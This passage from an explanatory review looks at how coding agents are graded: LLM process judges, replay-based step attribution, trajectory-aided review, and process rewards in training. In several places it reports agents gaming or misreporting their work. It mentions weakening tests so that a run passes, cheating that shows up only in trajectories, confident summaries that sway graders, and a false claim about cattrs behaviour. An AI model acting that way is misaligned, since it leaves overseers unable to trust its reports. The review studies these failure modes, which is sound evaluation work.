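| Passed the tests | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Failed the tests | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |

Over all 200 runs, a patch with a high process grade is four times as likely to be right as one with a low grade. But among patches that passed, the chance of being right is 50% whether the grade is high or low, so once you know a patch passed, the grade doesn't help predict whether it is right.

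Yan and colleagues define the added value of a process score as:

```
Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)
```

`E` is the consequence people care about, such as whether the patch is actually correct. `T` is the terminal status, the visible result of the run. `C` is the cost, and `S` is the process score. `m` measures how well a statistical model predicts `E` from the items after the bar. For `m`, Yan and colleagues mainly use the AUC, which Sahoo and colleagues also used to test AgentLens. Δ(S) is the improvement in prediction from adding the process score to the result and the cost, which is zero in the example above.

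`E` has to come from a separate check. If the same test run decided both `T` and `E`, the visible result would already determine `E`, and no score could add anything.

### An experiment with a hidden check

The agents in this experiment wrote tests instead of fixes. Each agent got a repository with an unfixed bug and the issue text, and had 14 actions to write a test that exposes the bug. For the median function, a good test would require `[1, 2, 3, 4]` to give 2.5. It fails on the old code and passes once someone fixes the bug. A test that mistakenly requires 3.5 will still fail after the fix, but both tests fail on the old code, so running them there doesn't show which one is right.

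Yan and colleagues told such tests apart by running them on the reference patch, which the agents never saw. A good test had to fail on the old code, pass on the fixed code, give the same results in a repeat run, and still fail when an unrelated patch replaced the fix. The agents produced 1,255 trajectories on 158 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 722 of them, the submitted test ran and failed on the old code, but only 208 tests met all these requirements.

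Five judges then read the same trajectories without seeing the reference patch or the final result. All were versions of the open model Qwen3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each judge rated five aspects of the work from 1 to 5, and the average was the process score.

| Judge | AUC of the score alone | Gain over result and cost | 95% interval for the gain | Gain with behaviour counts also included |
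|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 | 0.020 |

The four smaller judges did not detectably improve the AUC. They may still have improved it slightly, since checks with artificial scores showed that the method reliably detects gains of 0.024 but may miss smaller ones. The largest judge raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.876, and in direct comparisons it beat each of the others by about 0.03. Results were similar in a second family of models, where Gemma-3-27B added 0.049 and the two smaller models added almost nothing.

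The last column includes eight simple counts of behaviour, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran tests. With these in the baseline, the largest judge's gain fell to 0.020. Yan and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that a team could recover most of what the judge adds by logging the counts. Without the judge's score, adding the counts to the result and cost raised the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. With the judge's score as well, the AUC was 0.847, lower than the 0.876 with the judge's score but without the counts. Each prediction was for a repository left out of the statistical model's training data, and the extra inputs probably made the model less accurate on new repositories. The fall to 0.020 may therefore be due more to this loss of accuracy than to any overlap between the counts and the judge's score.

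It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the process. The judges saw the finished test along with the steps that led to it, so they may have been rating the test itself rather than how the agent worked. The "specificity" rating predicted the hidden check best, with an AUC of 0.753. The "recovery" rating, the only one of the five that wasn't tied to what the hidden check measures, had an AUC of 0.517, about the same as guessing. Giving a judge only the finished test would have separated the two explanations, but none of the experiment's conditions did that.

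The score helped most when the visible result was least informative. On runs by the weakest agent, the largest judge added 0.110, compared with 0.020 and 0.012 for the two stronger agents. Among the 722 tests that correctly failed on the old code, 42.0% of those with above-median scores met the hidden standard, compared with 17.2% of the rest. A team could use such a score to decide which submissions to check by hand. When Yan and colleagues rejected the lowest-ranked half of the submissions, they kept 97.1% of the good ones using the score, result and cost, compared with 93.3% using only the result and cost. The score barely helped in choosing between several attempts at the same task.

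These results come from small open models writing tests for Python projects, and two repositories supplied 91% of the good tests. A leading commercial model used as the judge might add much more than 0.050, or the gain might disappear when stronger agents write the tests.

### What the judge is told

Yan and colleagues also varied the information they gave the largest judge. When they included how the finished test had run on the old code, the AUC of the judge's score rose from 0.728 to 0.831. But the score's gain over a baseline of the result and cost stayed about the same, at 0.056, because the baseline already contained the result. Anyone who reports only how well a judge's scores match quality can therefore improve that figure just by giving the judge the test results.

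Showing the judge the reference patch made no clear difference, and neither did hiding all the tool output. Without that output, the judge had only the agent's own account and the finished test. The account may have been accurate enough, or the judge may accept what agents write. The 14B judge did grade worse without the tool output.

A false report of the result can lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code and inspect the agent's files, on five sets of tasks including SWE-bench Verified. After a judge reached a verdict, they asked it again with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and come to the opposite conclusion. The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts.

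In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the run in deference to the expert. For the two Claude models in the study, the judge similarly found the right answer and then dropped it in 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals. Judges changed their minds less often on SWE-bench Verified, where they can run tests, than on some tasks that are harder to check. But on SWE-bench Verified, the note was more likely to make judges accept a bad patch than reject a good one.

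Giving some weight to an expert can be reasonable, and outside an experiment such notes are often true. But if a judge follows the note, its score is no longer a second opinion. A team that wants a process score that adds information beyond the test result is safer keeping the result and earlier reviews from the judge.

### Judging a step in hindsight

A judge that reads a whole trajectory also sees what happened after each step, which is a problem if it has to say which step caused a failure. To do that, it must assess whether a different action at a given step would have improved the agent's chances, given everything that had happened so far. Later steps depend partly on that action and partly on luck and the difficulty of the task, and the judge has no good way to separate these.

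Suppose an agent assumes early on that callers always pass the median function a sorted list. Ten steps later it deletes the call to `sorted`, and a test fails. A judge that sees the whole run may blame the deletion because it comes right before the failure, even though the earlier assumption had made such an error likely.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tested whether judges do this. They used 499 runs in which GPT-5.5 had to find the files that needed changing to fix an issue. For 70 of these runs, they asked a judge to pick the step at fault, once with the whole run and its outcome, and once with only the first 60% of the run and no outcome. On average, the judge picked a step 21% of the way through the run when it saw only the first part, and 75% of the way through when it saw everything. When it saw everything, it picked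 a later step in 59 of the 70 runs and the same step in 10. Two other judges showed the same shift on a smaller set of runs.

Some of this shift is mechanical, because a judge can't blame a step it hasn't seen. If the judge chose steps at random, the average blamed step would move from 30% to 50% of the way through the run. The actual shift was much larger, and it remains when position is measured within the part the judge could see, moving from about 36% to 75%. But the judge that saw the later steps also knew the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show whether the steps or the outcome mattered more. Only 19 of the 70 runs had failed, and it isn't obvious what there was to blame in the others.

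When the judge could see the whole run, it chose a step that opened or revealed one of the right files 90% of the time, although such steps made up only 41% of the total. Its choices were therefore a good guide to the relevant parts of the log, but they don't show that the chosen step changed the outcome. Testing that requires running the agent again.

### Replaying a run from a chosen step

Researchers can measure a step's effect by resuming the run several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from before the step and 2 of 8 succeed from after it, the step seems to have cut the chance of success from 75% to 25%. The comparison is similar to a small randomised trial because agents choose their actions partly at random.

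Replay can identify a step's average effect for a particular agent, given everything that came before. It works only if the log contains everything the agent saw and the environment responds the same way each time. He et al. checked the second condition by repeating 100 actions, and the outputs were identical. The agent also has to vary its choice. At 5 of the 10 points they examined, the agent took the same action in every replay, so there was nothing to compare. There, they substituted another action, executed it and let the agent continue.

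Even a correct replay can mislead, because the agent also remakes all its later decisions. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that an irrelevant early step can seem important just because the agent later made the crucial decision differently. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome.

Steps can also share the blame. Suppose an agent drops the sort from the median function, then skips a test on an unsorted list that would have led it to fix the mistake. Avoiding either error would have prevented the bad patch, so each looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to 200%. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In a similar artificial case, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on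 artificial cases with known answers.

In real runs, the main obstacle to estimating a step's effect is the time it takes. A study by He and colleagues ran 1,901 continuations from 190 points, which took 12.7 hours. About 5% of the estimated effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, as chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. At half the points, every continuation ended with the same score. Where scores varied, the variation depended mostly on the task, not the step.

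Eight continuations per point can reveal only very large effects. Researchers would need almost 400 continuations on each side of the step to reliably detect a fall in the success rate from 55% to 45%. At the speed of this study, running that many from all 190 points would take about three weeks, and those points come from runs on just 38 tasks. The tasks may also have been too easy for single steps to matter much, since the agent found all the right files in 94% of the 499 runs.

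More sampling didn't solve the problem in another setting. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) ran 27,520 continuations from 172 steps in simulated household tasks and split them into two independent sets, using one to check the other. In the checking set, only 3 of the 172 steps had an effect clearly different from zero. Zhang also used scores to choose where to repair failed runs, but the chosen steps weren't clearly better than random ones.

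Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents, and replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before the job was done. The labels for those runs mark where the agent stopped, which is usually near the end. A rule that always selects the last step therefore matched between 67% and 96% of the labels without using the content of the runs. A judge's accuracy at locating mistakes means little without a comparison to such a rule.

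Replay estimates that are too noisy to grade a single run can still be useful in large numbers. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a coding model, which then solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% after equally long training on results alone.

### Giving the trajectory to a code reviewer

A trajectory can also help a reviewer find faults in the finished code, even if no one grades the steps. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this with 339 patches that three coding agents had written for the 113 tasks in DeepSWE. They had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each patch with the reference patch and write review comments, which gave them a list of 882 known problems. A similar procedure recovered about 81% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised about human pull requests.

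GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every patch in two different harnesses. It always had the patch and the repository. In some conditions it also had the trajectory, either as a complete record or in one of four more organised forms:

- **Messages** keeps the user's request and the agent's own text, and leaves out the tool calls and their output.
- **Self-selected signals** has the reviewer pick out useful evidence from the whole record before it looks at the code.
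- **Evidence-linked map** has the reviewer turn the record into a list of questions, each with a source in the log and a proposed check.
- **Adversarial scrutiny** has the reviewer study the code first, then use the record to challenge its own conclusions.

| What the reviewer had | Known problems found | Problems behind a failed task found | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and repository only | 23.03% | 22.90% | $0.36–0.56 |
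| Full trajectory | 25.87% | – | – |
| Messages | 29.03% | 30.81% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Self-selected signals | 27.83% | 31.65% | $0.60–0.91 |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 40.40% | $1.13–2.06 |
| Adversarial scrutiny | 27.08% | 32.49% | $0.71–1.06 |

Giving reviewers the full trajectory helped only a little, and it made the review slightly worse in two of the six combinations of coding agent and review harness. The reviewers opened only about 10% of its text. Organised forms of the trajectory raised the share of problems found by 4.05 to 7.32 percentage points. The map did best but cost roughly three to four times as much as reviewing the patch alone. Messages gave most of the same benefit for a few cents more than a patch-only review. The map's large gain on problems that explain a failed task is based on only 51 comments.

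In one task, an agent had to add a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. Developers can register their own conversion functions, and the agent wrote that its new code would still use them. The reviewer tested this by registering a function that always returns 999. The new code ignored it and returned 1, so the claim was false. The reviewer knew what to test from reading the agent's message.

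The reviewers who had only the patch didn't get the task description, while every form of the trajectory included it or drew on it. This is a serious flaw in the comparison, because some of the gain, perhaps a lot of it for Messages, may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. Nearly all the questions in the maps also cited later events in the run, so the reviewers used more than the description, but that doesn't show how much those events contributed to the gain.

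Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were valid, so some could also have been wrong. But the extra finds didn't come from writing many more comments, since reviewers with the map wrote 1,994 over all six combinations and those with only the patch wrote 1,945. The list of known problems can also be wrong, because a patch with a valid design can look faulty if it differs from the reference.

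### Why the studies give different answers

Of the three uses of a trajectory, Luo and colleagues' reviewers had the easiest. They only needed the log for hints about where to look, and could then test the code, so a misleading remark wasted some time but didn't have to affect the review. The judges in Yan and colleagues' experiment had a harder task because they had to score a run without executing anything. Replay is harder still because it has to show that one particular step changed the outcome. A better judge wouldn't help with this, since the difficulty comes from the randomness of the runs.

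How capable the reader is matters for the other two uses. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than Qwen3-32B, the only Qwen3 judge that added anything measurable. But even a capable reader must find the useful parts of a long record. Yan and colleagues could fit nearly every trajectory into the judge's prompt. Luo and colleagues' reviewers skipped most of the full record and did better with an organised version.

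The two studies also use different baselines. Yan and colleagues account for the visible result and the cost, but not for what a judge could learn from the finished test alone. Luo and colleagues account for the finished patch, but their reviewers didn't know which tests had failed. A failing test is often enough to locate the fault, so a team that has already seen the results might gain less from the map than the jump from 22.90% to 40.40% suggests. The gain on the other 829 problems, from 22.79% to 29.73%, is probably a better estimate of what a trajectory adds for such a team, although the missing task description affects that figure too.

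None of these studies covers the case that matters most in everyday use, which is deciding whether to merge a patch that has passed its tests. To measure what a process grade adds there, a study would need to use a leading model as the judge and test whether its grades improve predictions of maintainers' decisions over a baseline that includes the task description, the patch, the result and the cost.

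## What changes when the grade is used to train or select agents?

A team that only wants to measure an agent can tolerate a grader that makes some mistakes. The same mistakes do more harm when the team uses the grade to train the agent or to pick the best of several attempts. Training and selection both favour whatever the grader scores highly, including patches it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose 5% of an agent's attempts at a task are wrong patches that get full marks, and the grader is otherwise accurate. If the grade is only used to measure the agent, the score is five percentage points too high. But if the grade is used to select the top-scoring attempt out of 20, the chance that at least one of the 20 is a wrong patch with full marks is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Training adds another problem, because the agent changes in response to the grade. If patch D earns the same reward as patch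 A and is easier to write, the agent may learn to write mostly patches like D.

### School mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based training on a language task, using a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Both terms had already appeared in blog posts. Their outcome-based model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on the ones that reached the right final answer, whatever steps they took. Their process-based model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

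In the test, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose one either by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to predict whether a solution is right. People then looked for wrong steps in solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
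| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final answers, but the outcome-based model made more mistakes in the steps leading to them. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answered 12 after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The error rates for steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

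The reward model in the table was trained using only final answers, so every step in a solution was labelled "correct" if the solution ended with the right answer. But its ratings of individual steps agreed with human judgements 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad steps are more likely to lead to a good result. Patch D is an example of bad steps leading to a good result in code.

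In 2023 Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process-based training on MATH, a set of harder problems. Their model solved 78% of a representative sample. They also had about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the earlier study.

Labelling on that scale is expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to avoid it. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one method, Math-Shepherd, which continues a solution several times from a given step and grades the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A grader that scores individual steps is called a process reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that the value of a single action by an agent is rarely clear, so researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome.

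Many developers moved towards rewards that a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a passed test. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models whose training relied on running code.

### Rewards from tests and from text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

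```
advantage = (reward − average reward in the group)
            / standard deviation of rewards in the group
```

A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. If two attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them, even if one attempt came as close as patch B.

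Tests also require a working copy of each project. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided this by rewarding a model for writing text similar to the reference patch:

```
reward = −1                                  if the format is wrong
reward = similarity to the reference (0–1)   otherwise
```

Like BLEU, this reward would favour patch B over patch C. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may keep a model from exploring other solutions that work equally well.

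The training still helped. Given the right files and one attempt, the researchers' model, based on Llama 3.3, fixed 34.8% of the issues in SWE-benchVerified, compared with 29.6% for a version trained to imitate worked examples. A reward for exact matches worked less well because the model almost never reproduced a reference patch, so it was almost never rewarded. A crude similarity score is probably most useful early in training, when a patch that looks more like the human fix is usually better. It is a poor measure of quality once the model's patches are close to correct.

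The model's best-known result, 41.0%, also depended on running code. The model wrote 500 patches for each issue, and the system chose one partly by running tests the model had generated. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%.

### Choosing among attempts

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing a patch without the benchmark's hidden tests. In the first, an agent writes new tests for the issue. The system discards patches that break more of the project's existing tests than other patches do, then ranks the rest by how many new tests they pass. In the second, a language model reads the patch and the trajectory without running anything, and predicts whether the patch is right by answering YES or NO. The patch's score is the probability the model gives to YES, divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

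They applied both methods to 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified:

| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Model's score alone | 42.8% |
| Generated tests alone | 43.7% |
| Both together | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

Combining generated tests with a model's score works because the two graders fail in different ways. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Some tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The model's score separates patches more finely, but it can depend on how the agent describes its work.

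The combined method keeps only the patches with the highest model scores, then adds each patch's score to the number of new tests it passes. Since the score is between 0 and 1, it mostly breaks ties. If patches A and D both pass ten tests that use only sorted lists, the method picks the one with the higher model score. Even together, the graders achieved only a little over half of the possible gain from making 26 attempts.

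Shum and colleagues trained a stronger grader of the second kind, also called SWE-RM. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. Much of the improvement came from letting the grader read longer trajectories. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a version of the grader could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and its choices solved 67.4% of the tasks. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and its choices solved 74.4% of the tasks.

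Their experiments also show the danger illustrated by the example of the 20 attempts. Graders trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes chose worse patches as the number of attempts grew. Shum and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar trajectories, since a single wrong patch with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over all the correct ones.

SWE-RM takes the whole trajectory as input, but its training labels record only whether each patch passed the fail-to-pass tests. It therefore uses the process as evidence about the outcome and doesn't reward good work for its own sake. If the tests pass a wrong patch or fail a correct one, SWE-RM can learn that error.

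### A good selector can be a bad reward

Lightman and colleagues judged their graders by how well they picked the best solution, and others did the same. Shum and colleagues found that this test isn't enough if the grader will also supply rewards. Two of their graders were almost equally good at choosing patches, improving the score by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when Shum and colleagues used the graders' scores as rewards, the agent trained with one grader improved steadily, while training with the other collapsed.

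A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, and two graders score them:

| Attempt | Correct? | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 3 | no | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | no | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Both graders choose attempt 1, so they work equally well for selection here. But training uses every score, and GRPO compares each one with the average. Grader Y's average is 0.69, so GRPO would make the wrong patch in attempt 3 more likely and the right one in attempt 2 less likely.

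The two real graders differed in the same way. Their AUCs were 0.095 apart, and the one with the higher AUC was also three times as well calibrated. A grader is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the patches it scores at 0.9 are right.

With SWE-RM, the best results came from adding its score to the test result. A patch that passed earned 1 plus the score, and one that failed earned only the score, with a deduction of 0.5 if the agent hadn't finished. An agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. The same agents also took other benchmarks:

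| Source of the reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated grader | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

Training on SWE-RM's score alone worked about as well as training on the tests, which is useful for projects without tests. On SWE-bench Verified, though, the agent trained on that score alone improved quickly at first and then fell behind, probably because of the grader's errors. Training with the poorly calibrated grader worked far worse than training with either SWE-RM or the tests, and testing that grader only as a selector would not have revealed this.

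### Process rewards that can't overrule the tests

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a process grade only to distinguish between runs with the same test result. The model learning to fix bugs also acts as the judge. It compares pairs of its own runs on the same task and judges which was better and by how much. For failed runs, it looks for signs of progress, such as searching the right part of the project or making a plausible edit. The model has the reference patch when it judges runs, but not while it works on the task.

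In the main version, the judge compares only failed runs. A passing run earns 1, and a failed run earns between −0.15 and 0.15 depending on its rank. An agent can therefore learn from a group even when every run in it failed, but a failed run always earns less than a passing one.

After 400 steps of training on rankings as well as tests, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when it trained on tests alone. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained for 270 steps, the scores were 35.5% and 34.4%. Random rewards of the same size didn't produce the same gains, so the rankings seem to have mattered. But the gains are small, and Wu and colleagues report only the variation between repeated evaluations, not between repeated training runs. The agents' habits also barely changed. For example, the rate of testing after an edit rose from 0.301 to 0.311.

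Also ranking the successful runs brought no further improvement. For this kind of training, the useful information was in how the agent failed.

Other researchers grade individual steps. In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model scores each step against a rubric during training. After training, the same model compares the agent's possible next actions and discards the weak ones. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) explores process reward models for code as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

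Han and colleagues also use step grades to create training examples. At each step, a stronger model proposes several actions, and an automatic checker picks one. The checker gives credit for progress on the tests, useful debugging information and edits that move towards a hidden fix, and it takes points off for length and repetition. This produces short, tidy examples but favours the hidden fix, so an agent working towards patch C could lose credit for its edits, much as it would under SWE-RL.

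### Choosing which runs to imitate

Many open coding models learn by imitating recorded runs of a stronger model. Sahoo and colleagues point out that runs are chosen for widely used collections mainly by whether the patch passed. A model trained on such a collection learns from every passing run in it, including one in which the stronger model read the same file ten times before finding the bug.

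In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to be more selective. They scored runs using seven measures from the log, without a model judge. They gave the most weight to whether the tool output becomes less varied as the agent closes in on the fix, and whether each action matches what the agent had just said it would do. Other measures include whether the agent changes its approach after an error.

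From 38,382 eligible passing runs, they made several sets of 1,024 and trained the same model, with 30 billion parameters, on each. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Runs used for training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.4% |
| Lowest process scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| High process scores, with the same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
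| Highest process scores | 27.6% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o using a rubric | 28.4% |

Filtering by process beat filtering by test results alone by 2.8 percentage points with the log-based score and 3.6 with GPT-4o. A preference for short runs did not fully explain the gain. Grading the eligible runs with GPT-4o would have cost about $2,750, while the log-based score costs less than a dollar for the whole collection.

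The evidence for the gain is still thin. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a 2.8-point gain is 14 tasks, and the researchers trained each model only once. When they removed the measure of whether actions match stated intentions, the result fell to 23.0%, below the random set. The remaining measures are unlikely to be worse than random choice, so some of these differences may be noise. Early trials with a smaller model showed no stable difference between the methods.

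The harm from bad examples is somewhat clearer. The model trained on the highest-scoring runs solved 29 more tasks than the one trained on the lowest-scoring runs, which did worse than the original model. In the lowest-scoring set, 64.3% of the runs had obvious faults such as repeated commands or errors, compared with 13.6% in the random set.

One candidate measure in the study passed the numerical checks, which included ranking passing runs above failing ones more often than chance. But when the researchers included it in the score used to select runs, 99.9% of the selected runs showed the same simple pattern of behaviour. They dropped the measure because a student model also needs to see different ways of working.

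All these training results come from models that score well below the leading ones. A stronger agent may have fewer bad habits to remove, and its mistakes may be harder for a grader to detect.

### Rewarding the stated reasoning

The main objection to process rewards is that a model can learn to get higher scores without reasoning any better. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a process reward model's scores can do this by exploiting systematic flaws in the reward model.

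The risk is greatest when the reward depends on what the agent writes about its work. An agent that ignored the empty list can say it considered edge cases without changing the patch. Jain and colleagues found signs that such a statement could raise the grade. Their grader accepted a wrong patch for SymPy, and it gave the most weight to the agent's statements that the fix worked and that it had handled edge cases. These weights don't prove that the statements caused the verdict, but if the statements did, training on this grader's scores would encourage confident summaries.

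Rewarding a model for sounding careful would also make its reasoning less useful to reviewers. That reasoning is already incomplete, and the reward could lead the model to leave out more.

Rewarding only the outcome doesn't produce reliably accurate reasoning either. The model that wrote about going out "6 face masks every day" was trained on final answers alone. But when the reasoning isn't rewarded, training puts less pressure on a model to write what a grader wants to read.

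It is better to grade the agent's actions and leave its reasoning out of the reward. Wu and colleagues remove the model's thinking from each run before the judge compares it with another. The judge sees which commands the agent ran and what they returned, so the agent can't get credit for a test just by mentioning it. The agent could still learn to run pointless tests to look diligent. Limiting the process reward to 0.15 keeps those tests from earning more reward than a working patch, though they could still affect the ranking of failed runs.

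Uesato and colleagues also give an argument for process rewards, which is that an agent trained on outcomes has an incentive to tamper with whatever measures the outcome. If a coding agent weakens a test early in a run, for example, the later pass rewards that edit along with the rest of the run. A process grader that judges the edit by itself would give it a low score even if the test later passed.

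But this protection depends on where the step grades come from. Under a method like Math-Shepherd's, which grades a step by how often later attempts succeed, weakening the test would get an excellent grade. To avoid that, a person or model that understands the task has to judge whether the step was good work without relying on the result.

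## Which grade suits which purpose?

Most teams grade coding agents to choose a model, decide whether to let an agent work on their code, find out why its runs fail, or check that it follows their rules, rather than to train one. Xuan and colleagues argue that a team should choose which evidence to grade based on the claim it wants to make. The finished patch may be enough to show that an agent can fix bugs, but showing that it works safely also requires the trajectory.

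| Purpose | What should decide | What helps to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Hidden tests, with the same tasks and harness for every model | Cost, and a check of the trajectories for cheating |
| Deciding whether to deploy | Maintainers' verdicts on the team's own kind of work, and no breach of a hard rule | Repeated runs, cost and a sample of trajectories |
| Finding out why runs fail | The trajectories | Test results, which show which runs to read and whether a change helped |
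| Checking compliance | A check of each rule against the files and logs | Test results, reported separately |

### Ranking and deployment

Process grades shouldn't affect a model's ranking, because there is little evidence that a tidier run means better work when the test results are the same. Cheating is an exception, and it often shows up only in the trajectory.

For deployment, tasks from the team's own work are a better test than a public benchmark. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. That is enough to detect large changes, but not to tell two good agents apart. With 50 tasks and a success rate of about 50%, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way. Maintainers' verdicts should count for more than tests, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

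A team also needs to know how reliable the agent is. Pass@k needs only one success in k attempts, whereas pass^k measures the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, then:

```
pass@3 = 1 − 0.25^3 = 98%
pass^3 = 0.75^3     = 42%
```

The higher figure is relevant if someone will look at three patches and pick one that works, and the lower one if the agent works unattended and every job has to succeed.

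### Finding out why runs fail

A failed test shows that the patch is wrong but often not where the agent's work went wrong. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, combines several grades to find out. Plantenberg and Damonte, in *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles*, describe how the company evaluates its coding agent, Junie, in four parts:

- Outcome: which tests the patch passes.
- Efficiency: the time, money, tokens and tool calls the run used.
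- Patch quality: whether the change is in the right place and no bigger or more complex than it needs to be.
- Process quality: how the agent explored the code, made the change and checked it.

Programs measure whatever they can count, such as repeated reads of a file. Model judges handle questions that need interpretation, such as whether the agent identified the cause of the bug.

JetBrains used this method to compare Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 523 tasks. Opus solved 267 and Gemini solved 254. They had the same result on 430 tasks, while Opus alone solved 53 and Gemini alone solved 40. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five, so the resolve rates give little reason to prefer either.

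The other grades distinguish Opus from Gemini better. On one benchmark where they solved the same number of tasks, Opus averaged 184 steps and $2.79 per run, while Gemini averaged 271 steps and $1.24. On one task that both solved, Opus changed only the file that the reference patch changed. Gemini changed that file and four others, and made a change nobody had requested, which a maintainer might well send back.

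Both models failed 216 of the tasks, but according to the judges, each had at least partly identified the cause in more than 85% of these. In one task, both models recognised that a text was too long for a token limit, but they cut it short instead of splitting it. A team that saw only the failed tests might have tried to improve how the agent searches the code, although the trouble usually came later. The trajectories suggest other remedies, such as telling the agent to look for the same bug in related code, but the team still has to rerun the failed tasks to see whether a remedy works.

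Process findings shouldn't decide whether a run succeeded. In the same data, Opus finished 123 runs without executing anything to check its work, and 68 of those (55%) still solved the task, compared with 199 of the other 400 (50%). Plantenberg and Damonte warn that an unchecked patch may contain unnoticed bugs. That is a good reason to tell the agent to run the tests, or to run them before merging, but failing all 123 runs would have rejected 68 patches that passed.

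This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Plantenberg and Damonte don't report how often the judges agree with people. They say the judges rely heavily on a single reference patch and may mark down valid alternatives. A wrong label wastes some of an engineer's time during debugging, but it would do more harm in a decision about which model to buy.

### Rules that are part of the task

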